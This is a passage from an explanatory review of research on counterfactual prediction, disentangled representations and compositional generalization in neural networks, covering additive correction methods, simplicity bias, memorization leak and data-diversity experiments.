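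| Disturbance | First action, either world | Second action, world A | Second action, world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

In both worlds, the outcomes of each action are spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many occasions, so passive records and randomized experiments look the same. But if the first action has just given 0.9, the second would have given 0.9 in world A and 0.1 in world B. If the forecaster must guard against both worlds equally, the safest guess is 0.5, which would also have been the best guess before seeing any outcome.

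A more powerful model does not remove the ambiguity. Some generative models turn random noise into an outcome by a different rule for each action, so they could infer the noise behind an observed outcome and reuse it with another action. The paper proves that one can relabel the noise separately for each action, for example by replacing *u* with 1 − *u* for the second action, without changing the distribution of outcomes for either. The relabelling changes the model's answer about what the other action would have produced on that occasion, and no test on the original kind of data can distinguish the two labellings.

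Predicting what a different action would have led to under the same disturbance is harder than separating two factors. Researchers already know that the action and the disturbance are distinct, and they can record the action and set it at random. Setting it at random shows the full range of outcomes for each action, but not which outcomes of two actions would occur under the same disturbance. A counterfactual pair would show this directly, but a boat, for example, meets a particular current only once. Separating factors doesn't always require this information, since von Kügelgen and colleagues used data sets with no pairing between individual examples.

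The paper's method collects no paired outcomes. It uses the outcome observed on the occasion in question, a model trained on ordinary records, and an assumption that actions and disturbances have nearly additive effects:

estimated outcome = observed outcome + prediction for the other action − prediction for the action taken

If the model predicts that steering north takes the boat 10 metres north and steering east takes it 10 metres east, a boat that steered north and finished 10 metres north and 3 metres east must have drifted 3 metres east. The method adds this drift to the prediction for steering east and estimates that the boat would have finished 13 metres east. This is the same calculation as the tile customer's, and it is exact when the effects add. In the example with *u*, the method's estimate is always the observed outcome, which is correct in world A, but in world B its average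 squared error is four times that of always guessing 0.5.

The paper justifies near-additivity on physical grounds. When a motor and a current push a boat as separate forces, each alters the effect of the other only by first changing the boat's position or speed. Over a short enough time, this interaction is small. Halving the time cuts the method's squared error to about a quarter, measured as a share of the variance due to the disturbance. No method with the same information can improve on this rate for every system of this kind.

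The researchers tested the method in simulators, where they could replay an event with a different action and the same disturbance. They used these replays only for testing. The next table shows what share of the variance in the true alternative outcomes each method explained on four tasks: moving a robotic hand, swinging a ball in a cup, reaching with a robot arm, and carrying liquid.

| Method | Variance explained |
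|---|---|
| Ordinary model, without the observed outcome | 38–46% |
| Exact simulator, without the observed outcome | 49–51% |
| Correction applied to image features | 73–94% |
| Correction applied to physical quantities such as positions and angles | 86–96% |

The last version needs labels for the physical quantities in ordinary images. With outcomes swapped in from other disturbances, it explained at most 6%, so its success depended on the actual outcome of each disturbance. For an underwater vehicle, the score was 71–74% with the standard amount of data and 90–94% with sixteen times as much. In another test, the method chose an action that would have reached a goal in 35–69% of past events, compared with 14–23% for a planner that had the exact simulator but not the observed outcome.

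These successes depended on disturbances that the researchers designed. When they simulated a worn motor that delivered a varying fraction of each command, the correction to image features explained only 6–11% of the variance, compared with 41–42% for the ordinary model. The effect of such a fault grows with the command, so it does not simply add to the command's own effect. The method also failed when a small disturbance could determine whether a robot touched a block.

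Ordinary records can reveal some of these problems. For instance, if larger commands scatter outcomes more widely, the disturbance probably interacts with the command. But an equal spread does not show that the effects add, since the outcomes in worlds A and B have the same spread under both actions.

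## Which solution training selects when the data allow several

When the data and assumptions allow several solutions, the one that training reaches depends on the model, its starting point and the training method. A model with only two weights can show this.

Suppose a model gives each object the score *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ measure two properties. In every training example, *x*₂ = *c* · *x*₁ and the correct score is *x*₁. The model fits perfectly whenever *w*₁ + *cw*₂ = 1. The weights (1, 0), which use only the first property, therefore fit as well as (0, 1/*c*), which use only the second.

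Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Each weight changes in proportion to its own input, so here the changes are always in the ratio 1 to *c*. If both weights start at zero, they keep that ratio and end at

*w*₁ = 1/(1 + *c*²) and *w*₂ = *c*/(1 + *c*²).

With *c* = 1, both weights are 0.5, so the two properties contribute equally to the score on the training example (1, 1), and an object with only the first property, (1, 0), scores 0.5. With *c* = 3, the weights are 0.1 and 0.3, so on the training example (1, 3) the first property contributes 0.1 of the score and the second contributes 0.9. If the second property is a length, measuring it in feet instead of yards would change *c* from 1 to 3.

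Adding one example, (1, 0) with a correct score of 1, leaves only one solution, *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = 0. More training on the original examples doesn't have this effect because it never changes the difference between the weights. With *c* = 1, for example, weights that start at (1, −1) end at (1.5, −0.5). If the added example is rare, training may take a long time to reach the single solution. When 1% of examples are (1, 0) and the rest are (1, 1), the error in the difference between the weights shrinks about 400 times more slowly than the error in their sum, so a run that stops early will still split the credit between them.

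### One linking fact

Rydel (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, found the same pattern in larger linear networks trained to learn facts about entities and relations. If the entities are pictured as places on a map, the network learns a position for each place and a displacement for each relation, such as a step east, a step north, and a diagonal step. The diagonal step equals the other two combined, but the network isn't given this rule.

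In one experiment, none of the diagonal facts joined the two ends of a known east-then-north path, so the network could fit every fact with the wrong diagonal. Rydel then gave some networks a single fact joining two such ends. After 2,000 more passes through the data, networks with one, two and three layers answered 77.4%, 100% and 100% of the withheld diagonal questions correctly. Identical copies that continued training on the old facts got 10.9%, 3.2% and 2.6% right, almost the same as before the extra training.

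Even when the facts determined every such rule, the networks learned some rules sooner than others. Single-layer networks took about 4,000 passes to learn the quickest of 16 rules and 21,000 to learn the slowest, because the facts constrained some displacements more strongly than others. With three layers, the range was only 1,125 to 1,400 passes. These worlds were additive by construction, so the experiments show how training finds an additive rule when one exists, but they don't test whether the networks would detect the absence of such a rule.

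### Which tasks extend to new combinations

In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) extended this kind of analysis to kernel models. A kernel model turns each input into a fixed set of features and learns only the weights on those features. Gradient descent from zero finds the weights that fit the data with the smallest sum of squares. The split credit above is an example of such a solution. They assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share, so a red circle is as similar to a red square as it is to a blue circle.

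The output of such a model for a new combination is provably a sum of values, one for each component and one for each smaller group of its components that occurred together in training. With two components, such as colour and shape, the output for an unseen object is a value for its colour plus a value for its shape. For a training object, the sum also includes a value for that exact combination, which lets the model fit any training set.

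This excludes some tasks that look simple. Suppose that A and B belong to one hidden group and D and E to another, and the model must give a positive score to pairs from the same group and a negative score to the rest. If none of the following pairs occurred in training, then

score(A, B) + score(D, E) = score(A, E) + score(D, B),

because both sides add up the same four values. The left side should be positive and the right side negative, so the model must get at least one pair wrong. It therefore cannot learn to infer from A = C and C = B that A = B. It can infer from A > C and C > B that A > B, because subtracting one item's rank from the other's is a sum of two values.

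Lippl and Stachenfeld also tried the matching task on the codes of 1,800 models of the kinds Locatello and colleagues had trained to separate factors. These codes violated the similarity assumption but still did not lead to systematic success on new pairs.

### Memorization leak

A kernel model may also fail at a task it could solve with the right weights. In one of Lippl and Stachenfeld's examples, the model must add two numbers from −4 to 4, which it receives as arbitrary symbols. It trains only on pairs that include a 0.

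The correct answer for the training pair (3, 0) is 3. But a 3 in first place never appears without a 0 in second place, so "3" and "3 followed by 0" always occur together, like the two properties in the linear example. The model splits the answer between them in proportion to how strongly its features encode each one. Here, each number accounts for 0.4 of the encoding and their combination for 0.2. The 3 therefore contributes 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or two thirds, of the answer, which is 2, and the combination contributes the other 1.

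The new pair (3, 2) does not contain that combination, so the model adds only the two numbers' contributions, 2 and 1⅓, and answers 3⅓ instead of 5. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this "memorization leak", because part of what the model should have attributed to the components leaks into its memory of particular pairs.

They prove that the model multiplies every correct answer in the test set by the same factor,

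*m* = *pS*/(1 + (*p* − 2)*S*),

where *S* is the share for a single component and *p* is the number of partners with which every number appears in training. The proof assumes that both the partners and the full set of numbers average zero. With the partners −1, 0 and 1, the factor rises from 0.67 to 0.86, and the answer to 3 + 2 rises to about 4.3. It makes no difference whether the test numbers lie between the partners or beyond them. The leak disappears completely only if the features do not encode combinations, but then the model can no longer fit tasks in which the components interact.

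### A shortcut through the context

The second kind of failure arises when one component is a good but imperfect guide to the answer. Lippl and Stachenfeld use a task in which the answer is the category of feature 1 in one context and the category of feature 2 in another. Training leaves out the last row of this table:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Answer in context 1 | Answer in context 2 | In training |
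|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | Category 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Category 1 | Category 2 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| Category 2 | Category 2 | 2 | 2 | yes |
| Category 2 | Category 1 | 2 | 1 | no |

In the training rows, the answer is usually 1 in context 1 and usually 2 in context 2. A model can get two thirds of the examples right from the context alone and memorise the rest. In the missing row, this shortcut gives the wrong answer every time.

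Kernel models scored either 100% or 0% on the missing row, depending on how strongly they encoded pairs of components relative to single components. Each feature has three values per category, so the row contains nine pairs of feature values. When the researchers withheld only four of the nine pairs, the context predicted 9/16 of the training answers, and a much wider range of models succeeded.

### How well deep networks match the theory

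Lippl and Stachenfeld tested both tasks on networks that learn their own features from images. They trained convolutional networks on images of handwritten digits placed side by side. They trained residual networks and Vision Transformers, two other common designs for image recognition, on photographs of objects, with each kind of object standing for a number or category.

On the addition task, all three kinds of network gave answers to new combinations that were roughly proportional to the correct answers but too close to zero. Larger training sets reduced the error, as the theory implies. Placing the images farther apart also reduced it. The added distance made a convolutional network encode the images less as a combination, though this effect was much weaker in the Vision Transformers. On the context task, the networks did better than chance when the researchers withheld one or four pairs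 of feature values and worse than chance when the researchers withheld all nine.

This is good evidence for the direction of the effects, but the theory does not bound their size in deep networks. The networks also contradicted the theory when there were four partners, doing worse on numbers beyond the partners than on numbers between them. Deep networks behave exactly like kernel models only in special conditions, such as extreme width or large initial weights, and *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (2026) notes that other biases matter under other conditions. In an example from the thesis *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), deep convolutional networks restricted to kernel-like training could not efficiently learn hierarchical tasks, even when a network of the same design had generated those tasks.

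### Simplicity bias

In the linear example, the model relied mostly on the larger property. Real networks often rely almost entirely on whichever property is easiest to compute. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on diagonal data sets, in which colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the networks on the missing combinations to see which property each network had used.

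A simple feed-forward network and a Vision Transformer relied almost entirely on colour. They scored near 100% when colour determined the correct answer and 33%, the chance level, when another property did. A residual network also relied mainly on colour but made some use of size, shape and orientation. When colour no longer predicted the answer, the networks relied on size instead. The ranking of properties was much the same across ten random initialisations, so networks like these, trained on red circles and blue squares, would probably treat "dax" as meaning red.

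Scimeca and colleagues' explanation for this is that many more settings of a network's weights classify by colour than by shape, so training is more likely to reach one that uses colour. They link this to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a rule, because rules with short programs tend to take up more of the space of possible weights. Researchers call the tendency to learn such rules *simplicity bias*. The networks could also learn the other properties when the training set contained every combination. The earlier paper *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) likewise found that a network used the simpler of two equally good cues until some training examples made that cue misleading.

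### Learning two relations together or separately

Simplicity bias can also help. In *Disentangled Sequence to Sequence Learning for Compositional Generalization* (Zheng and Lapata, 2021), a small transformer read sequences that resembled "cat in house with garden" and had to identify the relations between neighbouring nouns. There were ten possible relations in each position. In the full training sequences, the first relation was always the same, while the second could be any of the ten. Shorter training sequences, like "cat on house", showed every first relation alone. The test used the 90 combinations left out of training.

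A model trained to identify only the second relation scored 100% on the test, while a model trained to identify both scored only about 55% on the second relation. The training data allowed either result because the first relation never varied in the sequences that had a label for the second. A model's answer about the second relation could therefore depend on the first without causing any training errors.

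Zheng and Lapata suggest that the first model ignored the first relation because doing so was simpler. The second model had to keep information about both relations in its representation of the middle noun, and changing one relation then disrupted how it processed the other. To address this, they marked which words mattered for each question, so that the model could form a separate representation for each answer. Scores rose to 100% for the first relation and 97% for the second.

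This supports their account of the interference. It's weaker evidence for simplicity bias, since they did not measure how simple the learned rules were. The marks also gave the model part of the solution, because whoever added them had to know which words belonged to which relation.

### The order in which networks learn combinations

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) followed diffusion models through training. These models turn random noise into an image step by step, guided in this study by a list of factor values. The training images showed large red circles and three kinds of object that each differed from them in one factor: large red triangles, large blue circles and small red circles.

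The model first learned the four training kinds, then new combinations that differed from a training kind in one factor, and finally the small blue triangle, which differs from every training kind in at least two. It drew rough shapes and sizes by the fourth pass through the data. It could draw blue in the nearer combinations by about the 20th pass, and in the small blue triangle by about the 40th.

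The last step looked sudden partly because an image counts as correct only if every factor is right. Okawa and colleagues illustrate this with a learner that has a fixed chance *p* of acquiring each ability at each step. The probability that it has all *n* abilities after *t* steps is (1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*)^*n*. If *p* is 0.1 and *n* is 3, after ten steps the learner has a 65% chance of having a given ability but only a 28% chance of having all three. After 30 steps, the chances are 96% and 88%. Okawa and colleagues suggest that this partly explains sudden gains in larger models. In their experiment, however, the model learned to change colour much later than shape or size, and that delay may account for most of the jump.

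*Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* (Yang, Park and colleagues, 2024) explains the order in which networks learn factors, using a simpler task where a network copies a list of factor values. A single-layer linear network learns each factor at a speed proportional to σ² + μ²/*s*, where μ is the strength of the factor's signal, σ² is the variance along that factor within each group of examples, and *s* is the number of factors. Doubling a signal can therefore make the network learn that factor almost four times as fast.

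Deeper networks sometimes moved towards the right answer for a new combination, turned back towards the training example with the strongest signal, and later recovered. Yang and colleagues found a similar dip in a diffusion model. A poor result midway through training therefore does not always mean the model will end with the wrong solution.

Sometimes the wrong solution does persist. Okawa and colleagues replaced the small red circles in the training set with small blue triangles. When they then asked for small circles, the model drew small triangles. Yet the four training kinds were enough to determine the missing ones under the additive assumption of Mahajan and colleagues, because

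small red circle = small blue triangle − large red triangle − large blue circle + 2 × large red circle.

A learner restricted to additive energies could have used this relation, but the diffusion model had no such restriction. Further training with large blue triangles added did not correct the model, and adding small circles made it forget other things it had learned. The result was much worse than in Rydel's linear networks, where one new fact was enough.

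These experiments used very simple images. When Okawa and colleagues repeated the work on photographs of faces, the order held only in part. The model learned one new combination before those in its training set. They attribute this to an imbalance between men and women in the data.

### Whether the simple solution is the compositional one

If training favours simple rules, and compositional rules are simple, training should favour compositional rules. *Improving Compositional Generalization using Iterated Learning and Simplicial Embeddings* (Ren, Galkin and colleagues, 2023) gives a proof to support the premise that compositional rules are simple. For example, nine objects that combine three colours with three shapes can receive nine two-part names in 362,880 ways. Only 72 of these use one part for colour and the other for shape. Each of the 72 has a short description, because it requires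 listing only three colour names and three shape names. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025), a later thesis, reports that networks also learn simpler mappings faster.

Both results compare a compositional naming system with arbitrary systems for the same full set of objects. When combinations are missing, other rules also fit the remaining objects, and some may be even simpler than the compositional rule. If the data contain only red circles and blue squares, a rule that uses only colour is shorter than one that uses both colour and shape. The bias that helps a network learn a compositional system from a full grid can therefore make it ignore a factor when the data cover only the grid's diagonal.

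The solution with the smallest weights can also differ from the one with the shortest description. In the addition task, the shortest rule is to add the two numbers, but gradient descent finds a solution that relies partly on that rule and partly on memorised pairs, because this makes the sum of squared weights smaller.

Ren and colleagues conclude that ordinary training does not reliably produce compositional representations. They added pressure towards simplicity by repeatedly training a new network to imitate the previous one and by pushing the representations towards a small set of discrete values. Together, the two changes improved predictions for new combinations of colour, size and background in simple images, but neither helped on its own. More varied data can reduce the need for such pressure, although *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found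 that accuracy fell by 27–95% on unseen combinations when the training combinations were not diverse enough.

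## Controlled experiments on images

Researchers who generate their own images can choose which combinations of factors a network sees in training. Some make two factors vary together most of the time, then check whether the network still gives each factor its own code. This mainly tests whether the network can discover the factors. Others leave some combinations out of training entirely, then test whether the network can handle them.

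### Factors that usually vary together

Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models on correlated images of simple shapes (a collection called dSprites), rendered objects in a room (Shapes3D) and a robot arm (MPI3D). In each version they correlated one pair of factors, such as an object's size and the viewing angle, and let the rest vary independently. They drew each pair of values with a probability proportional to

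exp(−(*c*₁ − *αc*₂)²/2σ²),

where *α* puts the two factors on the same scale. The pairs cluster around a straight line, and σ sets how far they stray from it, as a share of the factors' range. For factors that vary continuously, the three settings of σ (0.2, 0.4 and 0.7) give correlations of about 0.77, 0.40 and 0.16.

Even the strongest of these is weaker than the correlation of 0.96 in the earlier world where 2% of objects broke the pattern. The formula also gives every combination some probability, but at σ = 0.2 the largest objects at the smallest angle are about four millionths as likely as a pair on the line, and the researchers treat that probability as zero.

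They then scored how hard it was to separate two factors using a model's codes. Higher scores in this table mean more mixing:

| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Typical uncorrelated pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and viewing angle (Shapes3D) | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08–0.09 |
| Orientation and horizontal position (dSprites) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
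| Two movements of a robot arm (MPI3D) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15–0.16 |

Träuble and colleagues conclude that existing methods can separate weakly correlated factors but not strongly correlated ones. The scores clearly support this on Shapes3D, but the effect is small on the other two collections. They also found that standard disentanglement scores can fail to reveal that one pair of factors is mixed, because the scores cover all the factors at once. Such mixing matters when someone wants to use the codes to predict one factor while ignoring another, such as a person's sex. The researchers' measure of unfairness in such predictions rose with the correlation.

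The researchers repaired the codes using only 100 images with labels for the correlated factors. They found the two codes that mattered most for predicting those labels and replaced them with the predictions of a linear regression. The mixing score for size and viewing angle at σ = 0.2 fell from 0.38 to 0.17, and using 10,000 labels lowered it only to 0.15. At σ = 0.4 it fell from 0.26 to 0.10, close to the score for uncorrelated pairs.

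The small number of labels needed is less surprising because, by the earlier regression formula, a correlation of 0.77 requires only about two and a half times as many examples as no correlation. The linear repair failed in some cases, such as when a factor like colour had no natural order. A small neural network did better there.

Training on pairs of images that differed in one factor often separated the factors perfectly, without any labels. When the factor that changed was correlated with another, the researchers drew its new value from those that usually accompany the other factor's value, so the change was often small and the pairs never broke the correlation. These small changes were enough because each pair showed one factor changing while the other stayed the same. No such pair could exist if size were an exact function of viewing angle.

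The model whose codes tracked movement along the line, where size and angle change together, and departures from it could still handle new combinations. Given images of large objects at small angles, which it had never seen, it encoded and redrew them successfully. In a plot of its codes, lines of equal size and equal angle formed a slanted grid, and the codes of the new images fell roughly where straight extensions of the grid would put them. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers examined just one model closely and judged its pictures by eye. They also gave the model each new image to copy, so they did not test whether it could draw a combination on request.

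### Rewarding codes that recombine

When the true factors are correlated, a penalty for dependence between codes pushes a model towards mixed codes. Roth and colleagues instead train for independent support, which requires only that every combination of the codes' values can occur. In the world with 2% exceptions, correct codes for colour and shape have a correlation of 0.96, so the dependence penalty would be large, but the support penalty would be zero because all four combinations occur.

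*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (Jung, Lee and Hong, 2025) uses a similar idea, but its rule for recombining codes depends on the kind of factor. The method encodes two images, mixes their codes, and generates a composite image. It then uses a diffusion model trained on the same collection to check whether the composite looks realistic. It also requires the encoder to recover the mixed codes from the composite, much as in the code-swapping method of Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues.

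Properties such as colour and shape occur exactly once in each image, so the composite takes the code for each property from one image or the other. Objects can appear in any selection, so the composite may take any of the object codes from either image, as long as the total number stays the same. In one comparison on Shapes3D, a score that reaches 1 when each code predicts only one factor was 0.887 with the rule for properties, 0.127 with the rule for objects, and 0.175 without either test of the composites.

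With the right rule, the method averaged 0.837 on Shapes3D over ten runs, compared with 0.723 for the best competing method, and 0.458 on MPI3D, compared with 0.337. It is less clear why the method works, because the rotated codes for hue and size that unsupervised learning could not rule out would also pass both tests. Those codes are independent, so combining the first code from one image with the second from another always gives a valid hue and size, and an encoder could recover both codes from the composite. Jung and colleagues say their method has no theoretical guarantee, so the design of their networks may explain some of its success.

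They also tried correlating one, two or three pairs of factors in Shapes3D, following Roth and colleagues, with σ set to 0.1. If σ has the same meaning as in Träuble and colleagues' formula, the correlation is about 0.94. The average score fell slightly, from 0.837 to between 0.798 and 0.806. Each average comes from three runs, and the drop is smaller than the variation between runs.

In the main tests all the factors varied independently, so every combination was available. The correlated test made some combinations rare but did not deliberately remove any. Neither test shows what the method would do if a combination never occurred. The diffusion model used to score realism is trained on the same images, so if those images contained only red circles and blue squares, it would probably score a red square as unrealistic. This would penalise a model with separate codes for colour and shape,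 because its composites could include red squares, but not a model with one code for both.

The diffusion model might still accept some new combinations. Jung and colleagues trained it on scenes with two or three objects and show images it produced with one or four, but they did not measure its performance on withheld combinations.

### Perfect codes and a decoder that fails

Early experiments left some combinations of factors out of training and looked for a link between disentanglement scores and success on those combinations. According to *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2025), Montero and colleagues concluded in 2021 and 2022 that the two can be largely unrelated. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* cites Schott and colleagues (2021) among the evidence that common image networks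 generalize poorly to new combinations, with or without labels.

Liang and colleagues removed the encoder to rule out the possibility that it separated the factors in familiar images but misread new combinations, giving the decoder the wrong codes. They trained a decoder to draw a bright spot in a 28 × 28 image from the spot's correct coordinates. They withheld all positions in a square at the centre of the image or in one corner, but every row and column still appeared elsewhere in training.

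The experiments supplied the coordinates in several ways. In the simplest, one number gave the column and another gave the row. In another, one list of 28 numbers peaked at the column and a second list peaked at the row. Every version had separate inputs for the column and row, so the codes were disentangled by construction. The training positions also met the connected-graph condition for tables of sums, because positions outside the square linked each withheld column and row to the others.

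The decoders still failed in most of the withheld square, and in a consistent way. Given the codes for column 14 and row 14, a decoder would draw several spots, some in the right column and some in the right row. Its picture was close to the sum of two others, one made with the code for column 14 and an average of the training codes for rows, and one made with the code for row 14 and an average of the training codes for columns. The decoder had overlaid familiar pictures instead of drawing a single spot where the column and row cross.

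To see how this came about, Liang and colleagues followed the two coordinates through the network's layers. One of their measures was

1 − |*g*ₓᵧ|/(|*g*ₓₓ| + |*g*ᵧᵧ|),

where *g*ₓₓ and *g*ᵧᵧ measure how strongly a small horizontal or vertical move of the spot changes the layer's activity, and *g*ₓᵧ measures how far the two changes overlap. The result is 1 if the changes are perpendicular and 0.5 if they are identical. It declined gradually from layer to layer, and the layers also distorted distances, especially in the withheld region. Fitting the training pictures had mixed two coordinates that began completely separate.

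The task does not require this mixing. In correct pictures, moving a round spot sideways and moving it upwards change the pixels in almost perpendicular directions, except near the edges. A decoder that drew every position correctly would therefore end with a score close to 1.

The failure may also come partly from a general difficulty with gaps in the training data, whether or not they involve combinations of factors. In another experiment, which varied only rotation, Liang and colleagues trained a network to draw a handwritten 4 at any angle except those between 160° and 200°. At the missing angles, it drew a blend of the pictures at 160° and 200°.

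### Drawing each factor separately

Liang and colleagues found two ways to make the decoder succeed. Both made the network represent each coordinate as a pattern laid out like the final image. For column 14, this pattern is a vertical stripe, and for row 14 it is a horizontal one. Adding the stripes gives a cross, and if each stripe has a brightness of 1, the center of the cross has a brightness of 2. A later layer can then subtract 1 and set any negative values to zero, which leaves only a spot at the center, even if the network has never drawn one there.

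One method gave the network a separate 28 × 28 sheet of adjustable values for each column and each row, with two penalties that encouraged the sheets to have a simple structure. The version without penalties had the lowest error on training positions and the highest on withheld ones. With both penalties, stripes appeared in the sheets and the network drew spots in the missing square. It also succeeded when the missing region was a corner, so it was not just filling a gap between familiar positions. One of the penalties discourages variation along the rows and columns of a sheet, which comes close to specifying stripes. That penalty suits positions in an image, but its equivalent for colour and shape is less clear.

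In the other method, Liang and colleagues added pictures of single stripes to the training data. Each stripe showed one column or one row, and a special value replaced the other coordinate. A network trained only on stripes drew crosses at every position, including combinations of coordinates it had never seen. Networks trained on stripes and some spots outside the missing region drew spots inside that region.

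This greatly reduced the amount of data needed. When networks were trained only on spots, the number of pictures they needed to reach 90% accuracy grew roughly as *N*³, where *N* is the image width in pixels. With 2*N* stripes, about 7*N* spots were enough, or roughly 250 pictures in total for a 28-pixel image. Doubling the width would therefore double the number of pictures needed instead of multiplying it by eight. But each stripe also shows one factor with the other absent, which a spot can never do. This is the strictest form of James's condition, and colour and shape can never meet it.

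Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the task is a toy and do not claim that their methods would work everywhere. The task's simplicity makes the negative result convincing, because the decoder failed even with perfect codes.

### More combinations or more images

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* examines what data an ordinary network needs to recognise new combinations. The researchers took two factors with *n* values each and included *k* combinations for every value, so training covered *nk* of the *n*² possible combinations. They trained a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, to name both factors, and tested it on the remaining combinations. They set up the experiment to favour the networks, for example by using the test results to choose when to stop training.

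When each factor had three values and each value appeared in two combinations, training covered six of the nine possible combinations. The networks were almost perfect on those six, but on the other three their accuracy was much lower for some factors, falling by about 78% for recognising coloured digits. In each data set, accuracy fell much less for at least one factor. It fell by 3% for orientation on one collection of shapes and by 17% for object colour on Shapes3D. This fits the earlier finding that networks learn some properties more readily than others.

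Six cells of this kind always form a connected graph, so if scores were additive, the scores in those cells would determine the three missing ones. An ordinary network is not restricted to additive scores, and in this experiment it did not learn the additive solution.

To test whether more images would help, the researchers used three values of each factor and paired each value with only one value of the other factor. They raised the number of training images from 7,500 to 30,000 on some data sets and to as many as 120,000 on others, but accuracy on unseen combinations remained 60–80% lower than on familiar ones. They conclude that quantity cannot replace diversity. That is correct for this case, but the result was almost inevitable, because no number of images can separate factors that always vary together. A fairer test of quantity would add images to a set where the combinations already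 distinguish the two factors.

The evidence for diversity is better. Accuracy on new combinations improved when the researchers increased the number of values while leaving out one combination per value, even though the total number of images stayed the same. It also improved when they kept the number of values fixed and added combinations. They describe three stages:

| Share of combinations in training | Accuracy when a simple classifier reads the factors from the network's representation | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
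|---|---|---|
| Up to about 10% | Below 80% | About chance |
| 25–75% | About 100% | 60–80% |
| Above 75% | About 100% | Above 90% on most data sets |

The simple classifier in the middle column learned from examples of every combination. In the 25–75% range, the representation therefore contained information about both factors, but a classifier trained only on familiar combinations could not use it reliably on new ones.

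In the last stage, the representations also became nearly additive. A sum of one contribution from each factor explained more than 80% of their variation, and the contributions of different factors were almost perpendicular. Additivity and accuracy both rose as diversity increased, so these experiments do not establish that one caused the other.

### When two combinations per value are enough

The same paper gives a theoretical reason to expect additivity to help. Suppose the representation of each object is exactly a vector for its colour plus a vector for its shape, and that these representations span 2*n* − 1 dimensions, the most such sums allow when each factor has *n* values. By the paper's theorem, two combinations per value are then enough to learn a linear classifier that is correct on every unseen combination. With ten colours and ten shapes, 20 of the 100 combinations would be enough.

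The theorem needs a condition that its statement leaves out, because it also matters which cells the 20 are. Both of these arrangements include two shapes per colour and two colours per shape:

| Colour | Shapes in the ring | Shapes in the blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Red | circle, square | circle, square |
| Green | square, triangle | circle, square |
| Blue | triangle, star | triangle, star |
| Yellow | star, circle | triangle, star |

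The ring is connected. A learner can find the representation of a red star, which it has never seen, by the calculation

red star = red circle − yellow circle + yellow star.

Red and green never appear with a triangle or a star, so the blocks are not connected and the same calculation is impossible there. Two combinations per value are enough only if the cells form a connected graph.

The learner must also use the sums, and a good score on the training objects does not guarantee that it will. In the ring, a linear classifier could give one point to an object's true colour and two points to each colour that appeared with its shape in training. It would classify all eight familiar objects correctly, because the true colour would score three and no other colour more than two. But it would get a red star wrong, because red would score one point while blue and yellow would score two each.

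The paper avoids this by estimating a vector for each colour and each shape, then comparing new objects with those vectors. On networks such as CLIP, pretrained on large image collections, the method worked well for some factors and poorly for others.

### How new a combination is

With more than two factors, a missing combination may be more or less similar to the ones in training. *Scalable Evaluation* measures this with an index *c*. Suppose the factors are size, shape and colour, and small blue cubes are missing. If *c* is 2, the network may still train on small blue balls, small red cubes and large blue cubes, so it sees every pair of values in the missing combination. If *c* is 1, those are missing too, and the network has seen small things, blue things and cubes, but never two of these properties together.

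The distinction matters for deciding whether a network needs disentangled representations. A network with a single code for size and shape can still recognise a small blue cube when *c* is 2, because it has learned the code for "small cube" from small red cubes. It cannot rely on that code when *c* is 1. A network may therefore do well on tests with a higher *c* without having separated all the factors. Schott and colleagues used this easier kind of test, in which a new combination could match a familiar one in all but one factor.

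The researchers trained more than 5,000 models on six image collections, varying *c* while keeping the amount of training data and the number of combinations the same. No network could handle values it had never seen in any combination, and almost all were perfect when the test combinations also appeared in training. Between these extremes, accuracy usually rose with *c*. On dSprites and Shapes3D, accuracy differed clearly between *c* = 1 and the higher values, as one would expect if the networks had learned joint codes for some factors. Results from different studies are therefore hard to compare without knowing how much the test combinations had in common with the training combinations.

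The paper also compares ordinary networks with designs that favour separating the factors. The most direct design gives each factor its own sub-network, which can increase the number of parameters by 600%. A smaller design, called Attribute Invariant Networks, adds only 16% more parameters and improves accuracy on new combinations by 23.43% over the ordinary networks. This is good evidence that building separation into a network can help. But these networks learn from labels for every factor, so they do not have to discover the factors themselves.

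### Whether disentanglement is necessary or sufficient

Disentangled codes were not sufficient for compositional generalization in these experiments. Liang and colleagues trained decoders on connected data with perfect codes for column and row, but the decoders still could not draw the positions missing from that data. The ordinary network in the earlier experiment with two sprites also failed, even though it received the true factor values.

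Disentangled representations were also unnecessary, at least if disentanglement means that each factor must have codes of its own. Träuble and colleagues' model redrew unseen combinations even though its codes mixed the factors. That is only one model, but the theorem about additive representations gives a more general reason. Suppose a network stores hue + size and hue − size. Each number depends on both factors, but the pair is still the sum of (hue, hue), which depends only on hue, and (size, −size), which depends only on size. A learner can add and subtract such representations as well as disentangled ones.

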